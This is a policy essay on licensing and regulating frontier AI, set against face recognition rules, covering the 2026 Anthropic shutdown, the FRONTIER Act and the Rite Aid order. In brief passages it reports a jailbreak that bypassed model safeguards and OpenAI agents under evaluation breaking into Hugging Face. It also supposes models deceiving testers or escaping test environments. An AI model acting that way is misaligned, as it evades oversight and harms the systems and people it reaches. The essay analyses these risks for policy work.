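A permit for a general model therefore has to depend on something else, which could be the model's capabilities, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a network. Testers can measure some of these before release, but many dangerous skills are also useful. For example, repairing a security flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. A permit that depended on capabilities alone would also keep the best tools from defenders.

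A regulator could also base approval on safeguards, and permit a dangerous model if it reliably refused dangerous requests. But testers can't easily prove that refusals are reliable. If they make *n* independent attempts to bypass the safeguards and all fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be 0.03%, and at that rate about 30 of every 100,000 attempts by the public would succeed. Real attackers do better because they learn from one another's failures and share what works.

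The last candidate is the developer's conduct, including how it secures its models, tests them, responds to incidents and watches for misuse. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 conditions were of this kind. The weakness is that a well-run company can still release a dangerous model, and even excellent paperwork doesn't prove that a company is well run.

Changes after approval are also harder to handle. A developer may give a model new tools, adjust its training or loosen its filters every few weeks. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report, but not a new approval, after a "substantial modification", such as releasing the model's weights or adding a feature that requires a new risk assessment. Regulators would have to decide which changes count as substantial.

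A regulator of frontier AI, however, can monitor and recall products more easily than a regulator of face recognition. The seller of a camera system may never learn how a shop uses it, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can log every request, though this reduces users' privacy. The company can also withdraw the model within hours. This advantage disappears once a developer releases the model's weights. For hosted models, supervision after release is more practical than for most products, so a regulator can depend less on getting the first decision right.

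### The June shutdown

The American government first tried cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for testing, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

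On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking all developers of the most advanced models for early access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final order allowed 30 days for the voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as continuing the president's efforts to remove burdensome AI rules. Google and Anthropic praised the order, according to an AFP report in Aletihad (2026).

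Ten days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic the letter that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to get past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. Lutnick's letter came about a day after the discovery. It required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

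The administration cited a national security concern and its powers under export control law, and it has not published its evidence. It has a reasonable case for moving fast, since a jailbreak in a model that is very good at hacking could help foreign attackers within hours. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, fiercely criticizes the episode, but even it accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

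Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. According to Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, the company also said it had tested the model with officials, who had assured it the model was safe. These claims may both be true. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, notes that the officials who received Amazon's warning had not taken part in the earlier evaluations.

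Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days and private negotiations with the White House. The restored version had tighter safeguards and redirected more requests to weaker models. The administration did not explain which change had made the model safe enough.

The legal basis was doubtful too. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software stays on the server, according to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the restriction a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

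### OpenAI's launch and the unpublished framework

Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said that the government had requested it. No law required government approval, but OpenAI waited 12 days for it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

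By 3 August officials had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Some of it leaked after officials met technology companies the next day. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported an exemption in their headline, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. If the report is right, the review skips some open models, which nobody can recall after release.

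In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. It does not seem to have been published since.

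Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result de facto licensing. Londoño, who usually opposes Conner's side on regulation, calls it a licensing system in disguise. The label fits the events of June and July fairly well. The letter to Anthropic required an actual licence, and after seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. But two cases in one month don't establish a lasting system, and OpenAI may also have seen advantages in a cautious launch. While the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether later releases needed the same approval.

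### What the face recognition plan had and the 2026 arrangement lacked

The table compares the 2020 face recognition plan with the administration's arrangement and the FRONTIER Act. The middle column covers only what is public, and the framework itself may contain more.

| Feature | Face recognition plan, 2020 | US arrangement, 2026 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials judge | A product for a stated type of use | A named model | A company's safety practices, or a named model in an emergency |
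| Who decides | A federal office advised by experts | The commerce secretary for Anthropic, unnamed officials for OpenAI | Private verifiers report, and the commerce secretary can issue emergency orders |
| Evidence before release | Tests and a risk analysis suited to the use | No published standard | A public report on the developer's risk assessments |
| Duties after release | Error statistics, with a possible recall | None published | Incident reports within 72 hours and regular outside assessments |
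| Limits on use | Uses outside the stated purpose are illegal | Foreign users barred, or access for chosen partners only | An emergency order can restrict particular users or purposes |

The 2020 plan also had gaps, but a company applying to the proposed office would have known what to submit. Anthropic apparently passed the government's tests, then lost access to its market because of a warning it could not examine.

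CAISI, which is part of NIST, could publish the level of risk that would stop a release and keep its test questions private, as NIST keeps its face recognition photos private. The administration could argue that publishing the questions too would help developers train their models to pass the tests, or show attackers where to look.

The EU's 24-hour deadline for police to seek approval of an emergency face search also suggests a way to handle urgent cases. The June letter took effect at once, and no outside body had to review it by any deadline.

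### The FRONTIER Act

Under Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9925, the government would license private companies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers, instead of licensing models. The bill grew out of the draft Great American AI Act. It has five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

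A developer would need a verifier only if it had trained a frontier model and, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. It would also review models the company uses only internally, which a permit for public release would not cover. Developers would get up to a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one with room for clients, so the system could take well over a year to start.

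The bill counts precautions as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, this test could permit a model with a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster if it would bring $100 billion in benefits, because the expected loss is $50 billion. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but the patient who risks a drug's side effects is usually the one it might cure, whereas the victims of an AI disaster might never have used the model.

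The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's release, internal use or development in an emergency. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement that the danger is imminent, and would lapse after 45 days at most. The secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if time were too short. After offering a hearing, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it with new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day and could lead to prison. This procedure would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

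Sexton thinks the bill has a gap because it wouldn't require anyone to decide, before a model is released to the public, whether to block it. The verifier would examine the company on a schedule, and the secretary would act only in an emergency. He would prefer a mandatory review of every frontier model, run by either CAISI or verifiers. That would be a true licence, and it would cause the delays that licensing brings.

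Reporting rules are stricter. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. On its reading, a developer would have to report within 72 hours any model that breaks out of its test environment. This could give regulators early warnings that face recognition offices rarely get, because a false match often stays hidden until somebody is arrested.

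The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, so Portland's ban on face recognition in shops would remain in force. The bar on state laws has no end date, whereas the one in the June draft would have ended after three years. The bill would partly offset this loss of state power by letting state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the rules.

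*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that neither the bill nor any of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### The Senate and the American AI Security Act

A July 2026 U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and enable testing of frontier models before public release. In September, senators were negotiating a broader law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under that duty, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent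 Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies objected in advance to a weak version. It asked Senate leaders, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), for safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The coalition also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, a danger that no release permit would address.

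Two days later, on 18 September, members of Congress introduced the American AI Security Act. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes its requirements as mandatory, unlike the voluntary system in the June order. It does not appear to have become law either. All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

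### Would large companies control the regulator?

Critics of licensing have warned since 2023 that the biggest developers would shape the rules and then use them to keep competitors out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that year that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and become hard to enforce as training got cheaper. The 2026 framework adds to the worry about big developers' influence, since large companies saw it while open-source developers mostly did not.

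Rasser replies that a lack of formal rules also lets companies influence the government. In June, unpublished claims by Amazon apparently led officials to shut down Anthropic's products. Amazon's motives are hard to judge, because it sells its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic. Under the statutory review agency that Rasser proposes, experts would have checked Amazon's claims before officials acted.

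The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds would protect small companies from most of the costs. The verifiers are a more serious concern, because very large developers would choose and presumably pay them. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement with banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. A verifier would have only a handful of possible clients, so it might lose a third of its income if one left. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over disasters unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct.

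To guard against this, the bill requires verifiers to prove their independence from the industry, and the government would revoke the licence of any verifier that approved precautions that turned out to be inadequate. Congress's auditors would review the market every year. It would be simpler for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from fees on developers, so that a verifier could not lose a client by being strict.

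### Are the tests good enough?

Some critics doubt that anyone can test a frontier model well enough to justify blocking it. Suppose that 5% of new models are unsafe, and that a test catches 70% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would fail 35 unsafe ones and 95 safe ones. About 1.7% of the approved models would be unsafe, down from 5% without the test, but nearly three quarters of the blocked models would be safe.

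Whether this is acceptable depends on how long a block lasts. Delaying 95 safe models for three weeks might be justified if it stops 35 that could help kill thousands of people, but banning the 95 for good would be much harder to defend. Weak tests are therefore a reason for short, renewable orders and further testing, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers work. They are also a reason not to advertise an approved model as safe.

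Better tests would need more money. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million a year. A company that barely qualified as very large under the FRONTIER Act would spend more than 200 times CAISI's current budget on AI each year.

### Would a permit violate free speech?

AI models produce text and images, so a rule against releasing one without permission could be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was unconstitutional, partly because officials had too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the decision is not binding. But the encryption rule closely resembles Lutnick's letter.

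The government could answer that it is restricting what a product can do rather than restricting speech, as it does when it stops the sale of a faulty medical device. The FRONTIER Act strengthens this argument by excluding risks from information that people can already find elsewhere. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of the case.

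Whether a permit system survives a court challenge could depend on its procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must act quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to justify a provisional order at a hearing, but the Commerce Department would run the hearing. Except for some constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final. If judges treated releasing a model as speech, this part of the bill would be vulnerable.

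A secret process creates a different danger for speech. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could privately demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of approval. A company that agreed would have little reason to disclose the changes.

### Could officials favour their friends?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration in June. In March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how the military could use its models. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5 and asks whether officials would have reacted the same way to a jailbreak of OpenAI's model. Nobody has shown that the shutdown was retaliation, but because there was no published standard, neither side could show whether officials had treated Anthropic differently from its rivals.

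In a further example from the Center for American Progress, the government could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted early user of a new model and refuse the Democrats. A face recognition permit would give officials less opportunity for such favoritism, because each permit covers a single type of product, whereas a decision about a frontier model affects every business that depends on it.

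Londoño opposes an FDA for AI, which he expects to be slow and political, but he thinks the informal system may be worse. A formal agency would at least have to give public reasons and hear appeals.

The FRONTIER Act would fix only part of this. Anthropic would have received a written description of the alleged danger, and Congress would have had a copy within three days. But the commerce secretary, a political appointee, would have the final say. The entire 18-day shutdown could also have happened under a provisional order, before the secretary had to rule on Anthropic's appeal and before a court could assess the evidence.

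## Should rules attach to uses, to models or to companies?

Most harms from face recognition depend on who searches for whom and what they do with the result, so rules on uses fit it fairly well. They fit frontier AI less well, because some of its dangers can arise inside the company developing it, before any customer has used the model. Rules on the few companies that build such models suit those dangers better. Some scholars reject all of these approaches for face recognition and want to ban the technology outright.

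### The case for regulating uses

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Perault wants governments to enforce the laws they already have against fraud, discrimination and unfair trade, and to train prosecutors to handle cases that involve AI. He also warns that rules on development would favour large companies, which can afford dozens of lawyers and engineers to help them comply. He writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would benefit from lighter rules.

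In his letter *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng gives the more practical reason that developers can't control what other people do with a model. A model asked for a glowing product review can't reliably tell a satisfied customer from a spammer. Ng therefore supported a federal ban on fake reviews and a Senate bill to penalise people who make sexual deepfakes, whatever software they use. He was still arguing for limits on harmful applications in 2026, and in February of that year John deVadoss argued in IEEE Spectrum for regulating AI by use.

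Face recognition is a good example of why rules should attach to uses. The same comparison of two faces can unlock a phone or identify a protester, and only a rule that mentions the purpose can allow one and forbid the other. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, adds that the organisations that deploy AI know the most about the setting in which it is used, and that agencies already oversee many of them.

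The hammer comparison has a limit, though. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball takes the idea behind it further and prefers rules on conduct that ignore the technology altogether. Ball points out that anyone may legally guess a person's mood from their face, and sees no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT from doing the same in a European school or office. By that reasoning, a shop could use face recognition freely, since a guard may legally recognise a shoplifter. But a guard remembers perhaps a few dozen faces, while software can check every customer in every branch against tens of thousands, so a law that treats the two alike will miss harms that come from the scale of the search.

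### The case for regulating models

Supporters of rules on models want to act before release, because some harms are irreversible and some happen too fast for courts to help. Curl and Rozenshtein add that products can inherit a flaw from their underlying model, so one repair by the developer may replace hundreds by its customers. Rules on models could also leave users alone. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Ball quotes, argues that policing uses means checking what everyone does with everything, whereas only the developer has to deal with a rule on its model.

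A law that regulates models has to say which models it covers, preferably before anyone has built them. Most such laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model this is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The factor is 6 because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the model.

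Leading models seemed to be trained on around 15 trillion tokens in early 2025, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Training a model with 400 billion parameters on that many tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Caputo explains why compute appealed to lawmakers. For several years, using more of it reliably produced more capable models, so a regulator could roughly predict what a training run would yield. Large runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide and only rich companies can afford them. And a developer can calculate in advance how much compute a run will use, but not whether the model will have a dangerous ability.

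The link between compute and capability has since weakened. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by working on them for longer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The extra computing happens when someone asks a question, so a training-compute threshold doesn't include it.

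Ball estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that training also becomes around 400% more efficient each year. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell by only three quarters each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 6 × 10^24 two years later, which is also below the EU's threshold. Lowering the threshold to keep up would bring many smaller developers under the rules.

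Companies and regulators can also disagree about what to count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data with an older model. The developer crosses the American threshold only if the second figure counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions about failed runs, abandoned experiments and models that keep learning after release, and expect states to answer them differently.

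These are good reasons not to treat compute as a measure of danger, but it can still work as a first filter. The EU treats its compute threshold as a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the law implies, because officials need some way to decide where to look.

A compute threshold would be useless for face recognition. By a rough estimate, training a strong open model takes 10^19 to 10^20 operations, at least 100,000 times less than the EU's threshold. Accuracy is a more sensible test, and Virginia uses it, but a rule on accuracy can't prevent harm from a correct match.

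### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large developers, whatever their models look like. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. They illustrate this approach with a rule for anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Legislators can keep track of which companies those are more easily than they can track changes in training methods, and startups would be exempt without having to prove anything.

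Supporters of regulating companies compare AI developers with banks. A bank's products depend on how the bank behaves every day, so regulators supervise the bank, whereas they can approve a drug once because pills rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory. Frontier developers likewise keep changing their models, and new attacks on those models keep appearing. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) also argues against one-off certification, on the grounds that nobody can test how a system will behave with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

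Supervising the company also avoids arguments about which changes make a model new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and how it had looked for them. They leave open how strict the rules should be, describing options that range from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power stations face.

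A company might try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already allow related firms to be treated as one, and that with so few companies involved the trick would be obvious. They have a weaker answer to the risk that dangerous abilities will spread to developers far below the threshold. They admit this and suggest making critical infrastructure harder to attack. The spread of capable open models makes that gap more serious than it was in 2025.

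The proposal to regulate AI companies by their yearly research spending expressly leaves out face recognition, and Clearview AI shows why. The valuation used in Clearview's class settlement implies the whole company was worth roughly $225 million in January 2024, less than a quarter of the yearly spending that would trigger the rule. Its research wouldn't count towards the total anyway, because the proposed definition covers only general-purpose AI. Clearview is dangerous because of the photos it has collected, and it didn't need a large research budget to collect them.

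### The case for banning the technology itself

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, think regulating face recognition by use will fail. They consider the technology the most dangerous surveillance tool ever invented. In 2018, they argued for a total ban in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* and warned against judging the technology by its conveniences.

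Part of their argument is that people can't easily hide their faces and a camera can capture one from far away, whereas taking a fingerprint usually requires contact. Governments also already hold large collections of named faces, such as driver's licence photos, as Hartzog notes in Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*. A government that wants to track people therefore has most of what it needs before it buys any software.

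Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even harmless-looking uses get people used to the technology, so they accept the next use, and that American law speeds this up. *Privacy Nicks*, a 2024 law review article, describes how this might happen. Lawmakers react to large invasions of privacy but ignore small ones, such as a camera in a doorbell or a watch, until constant surveillance seems normal. On this view, a ban on police use could make things worse, because the uses it leaves out would seem acceptable.

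Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that consent doesn't solve the problem either, because individuals can't understand the risks well enough to agree to them and because surveillance also threatens interests that people share. For example, a shopper who agrees to be scanned helps support a camera that scans everyone else.

Stark (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He compares face recognition to plutonium, which has a few legitimate uses under very strict controls, and would ban it for almost all practical purposes. One of his reasons is that software that sorts faces reinforces discredited ideas about race and gender, whatever its makers intend. That reason applies most clearly to software that labels people by race or gender, and less obviously to a phone checking its owner's face.

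Some of what has happened since fits the prediction about habit. American immigration officers went from checking faces at airports to scanning people in the street with an app. Meta brought face recognition back to catch scam advertisements, and less than 18 months later was reportedly planning to put it in camera glasses. San Francisco loosened its ban within a year so that city staff could have phones that unlock by face. None of this proves that the earlier, harmless uses caused the later ones, since immigration officers had their own reasons to want the app. There is also evidence against the prediction. Apple introduced face unlocking in 2017, and most of the city bans followed within four years, so people who used the technology every day could still object to the police using it.

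A total ban would be easiest to enforce against companies that sell products openly, such as Apple and Amazon, and hardest against someone who already has a copy of the software. It would therefore remove many of the benign uses first. Hartzog and Selinger would accept that loss because they think the dangerous uses spread through the benign ones. In an opinion piece, they nevertheless called limited bans, such as those on police body cameras or in schools, "an important start". In the short run, then, they can support the same bills as people who want only to restrict certain uses.

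### The Rite Aid order

In December 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement that would ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. Congress had passed no law on face recognition, so the agency relied on its general power to stop unfair business practices, an approach close to what Perault recommends.

According to the agency's complaint, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or causing trouble. Employees added pictures from security cameras and their own phones to a gallery that grew to include tens of thousands of people. For most entries, employees had instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The company didn't tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from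 revealing it.

The system made thousands of false matches. The FTC says a single photo set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle in one five-day period. If each of those stores scanned 500 customers a day, that would be about one alert for every 360 customers. Another photo, uploaded in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99% of them in the Los Angeles area. False alerts were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than at stores in mainly white areas. Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families, and sent some away without their medicine.

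A rule on models might have prevented some of this, since one vendor's terms disclaimed all responsibility for accuracy and Rite Aid didn't ask whether anyone had tested the product. But even good software could have failed at Rite Aid, because the company chose to use blurred photos, gave its staff little training on false matches, and kept telling them to act on the alerts.

The settlement therefore went well beyond the ban. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and any algorithms built from them, so the order covered some models, but only Rite Aid's. To use another kind of biometric security system, the company would first have to show that the system was accurate. It would also have to notify people it added to the gallery, answer their complaints in writing, and switch the system off if it couldn't control the risks. These conditions resemble those in the 2020 licensing proposal, except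 that they applied to one company after the harm had occurred.

The order is weak evidence that such bans work. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations. The company said the technology was a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier, before the investigation began (VentureBeat, *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*). The ban therefore only stopped Rite Aid from starting again, and the chain closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years after the settlement (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). Other retailers may have become more careful because of the case, but nobody seems to have measured this. The agency also took until 2023 to act on conduct that began in 2012.

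### Harms that arise before any customer uses a model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to the independent evaluator METR. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several other ways harm could start inside a developer. A foreign government might steal the method for building a powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep a model under control. A model might learn during training to deceive the people who test it. A company might take risks by using an unreleased model to trade on financial markets.

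Rules on customers can't prevent any of this. Perault could reply that the developer is also a user of its own model, and that hacking and fraud are already illegal. That reply works for the trading example, where somebody chose the use. It works less well if a model does something nobody asked for, because many crimes require intent, and suing afterwards helps only if the victims can recover from the harm. Lawmakers could define testing and internal research as regulated uses, but very few companies train frontier models, so those rules would in effect be rules on companies.

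Rules on models fail if they apply only at release and work better if they apply during training. A compute threshold at least lets a regulator know that a large training run is under way. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be hard to apply, because a model's abilities are most uncertain during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if the law covered only models with known dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

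Rules on companies are the best fit here because they can cover security, staff vetting, testing and internal use, including risks that no single model creates. For example, a developer might have one model that is good at acting on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has it. Testing each separately could miss what they can do together. However, regulators would see mostly what the company shows them, so they would need inspectors or protected whistleblowers, as well as the authority to review unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act would give its verifiers that authority.

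A ban on developing frontier AI would prevent these harms if everyone obeyed it, but it would also give up the benefits, and a government couldn't enforce it on developers abroad. Hartzog and Selinger's argument doesn't transfer easily to frontier AI, because it depends on particular features of faces.

Illinois law and the EU's data protection law treat Clearview's collection of faces as a violation, whether or not a customer ever searches for them. Some of the most effective action against face recognition has therefore concerned how a company built its product, which a rule limited to uses would not have covered.

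### Are rules on uses lighter?

Supporters of regulating uses usually say it burdens innovation less. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, disagrees. In a passage that Ball quotes, he argues that rules on uses often cover far more activity than rules on the technology, and gives the EU's AI Act as an example.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same argument with HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required companies that develop, distribute or use AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system that could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan, insurance, housing or similar opportunities. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that the term could include minor steps leading to the final decision.

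Under the bill, a company that advertises a job on a social network might have to write an assessment, because the network's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. It might need another if it used a chatbot to help draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the employer as a small business, which weakens their example because, by their own account, the bill exempted small businesses. But the example works for any larger employer.

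In a hypothetical case where 5,000 large employers each used AI at five steps of hiring, and each step required 40 hours of paperwork a year, the total would be a million hours. If ten frontier developers each spent 20,000 hours on safety reports, their total would be a fifth of that. The bill would also have required employers to answer technical questions outside their expertise, and some might have avoided AI to escape the work.

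This is a good argument against HB 1709, but it doesn't apply to every rule about uses. A narrow ban binds few people and usually requires no paperwork from anyone else. When Portland banned face recognition in shops, a bakery that had never used it didn't have to do anything. San Francisco's ban applies to the city's own departments. HB 1709 was burdensome because it imposed duties on everyone who used AI for a broad class of "consequential" decisions, most of whom were doing nothing wrong.

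Narrow bans have drawbacks too. They can stop a shop from using face recognition to catch thieves, and a short list of prohibited uses will miss harms that nobody predicted. Broad duties are meant to cover those harms, which is the best reason for having them.

Legislators have found the narrow version easier to pass and keep. In June 2025 Texas enacted a different law, which for private companies mostly forbids a short list of intentional abuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The EU has kept its bans on scraping faces and on reading employees' emotions but postponed its broader duties for high-risk systems. Curl and Rozenshtein report that in 2024 Colorado passed a law similar to HB 1709, then delayed it until at least June 2026. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill.

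### What favours each target

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest matching the rule to the harm and to whoever can prevent it most cheaply, rather than choosing one target for every harm. The table applies their approach to the four positions.

| Target | Where the risk arises | How many actors | Can regulators see misuse? | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | In a particular decision about a person | Few, or many whom an agency already oversees | Yes, through victims, logs or inspections | Mostly, by correction or compensation |
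| Models | In an ability that every copy shares | Few developers but many users | Rarely, once people have the model | No, or too slowly |
| Companies | In training, security or internal use | Very few, and large | Only with access to the company | No, or too slowly |
| The technology itself | In nearly every use, or in its spread | Few suppliers | Sales yes, private use rarely | No |

Face recognition by a city's police meets the conditions for a rule on uses. The risk lies in the search and the arrest, there is only one department to regulate, and the city can require logs. The city can also compensate someone the police wrongly arrest, though it can't give back the days in jail. Face searches by stalkers meet almost none of these conditions, so rules on the search sites make more sense than rules on the person searching.

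The number of companies involved can be a reason for or against regulating developers. Regulators can supervise ten developers closely, but doing the same for 5,000 employers would cost far more. However, rules that are expensive to follow can reduce the number of companies, and those that remain may gain more influence over the regulator. If small developers can cheaply build the same product, strict rules on large ones may only move customers to suppliers who ignore the rules.

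Visibility matters because, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Auditing search logs will therefore probably do more than raising fines to make police obey a city's ban. Where nobody can see misuse, a rule has to apply earlier, to the people who supply the model, the data or the computing power. Rules at that stage are less precise, since a limit on advanced chips slows medical research as well as weapons research.

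Lawmakers can wait longer to regulate when harm can be undone. Let *p* be the chance that a harm occurs before they can respond, *H* its size in money, and *r* the share that can later be reversed or compensated. Waiting then costs *p*(1 − *r*)*H* on average, and a rule made in advance is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Suppose a new shop camera has a 50% chance of causing $1 million of harm, of which courts can put right 80%. Waiting costs $100,000, so a ban that costs shops $5 million would be hard to justify on these grounds. If a model has a 1% chance of helping to cause an irreversible $100 billion disaster, waiting costs $1 billion, so a safety rule that costs $500 million is worthwhile.

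The calculation depends heavily on *p*, which experts can estimate much better for shop cameras than for frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore start with rules that make companies disclose what they find. Such rules do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and they give lawmakers better evidence to decide whether to require more.
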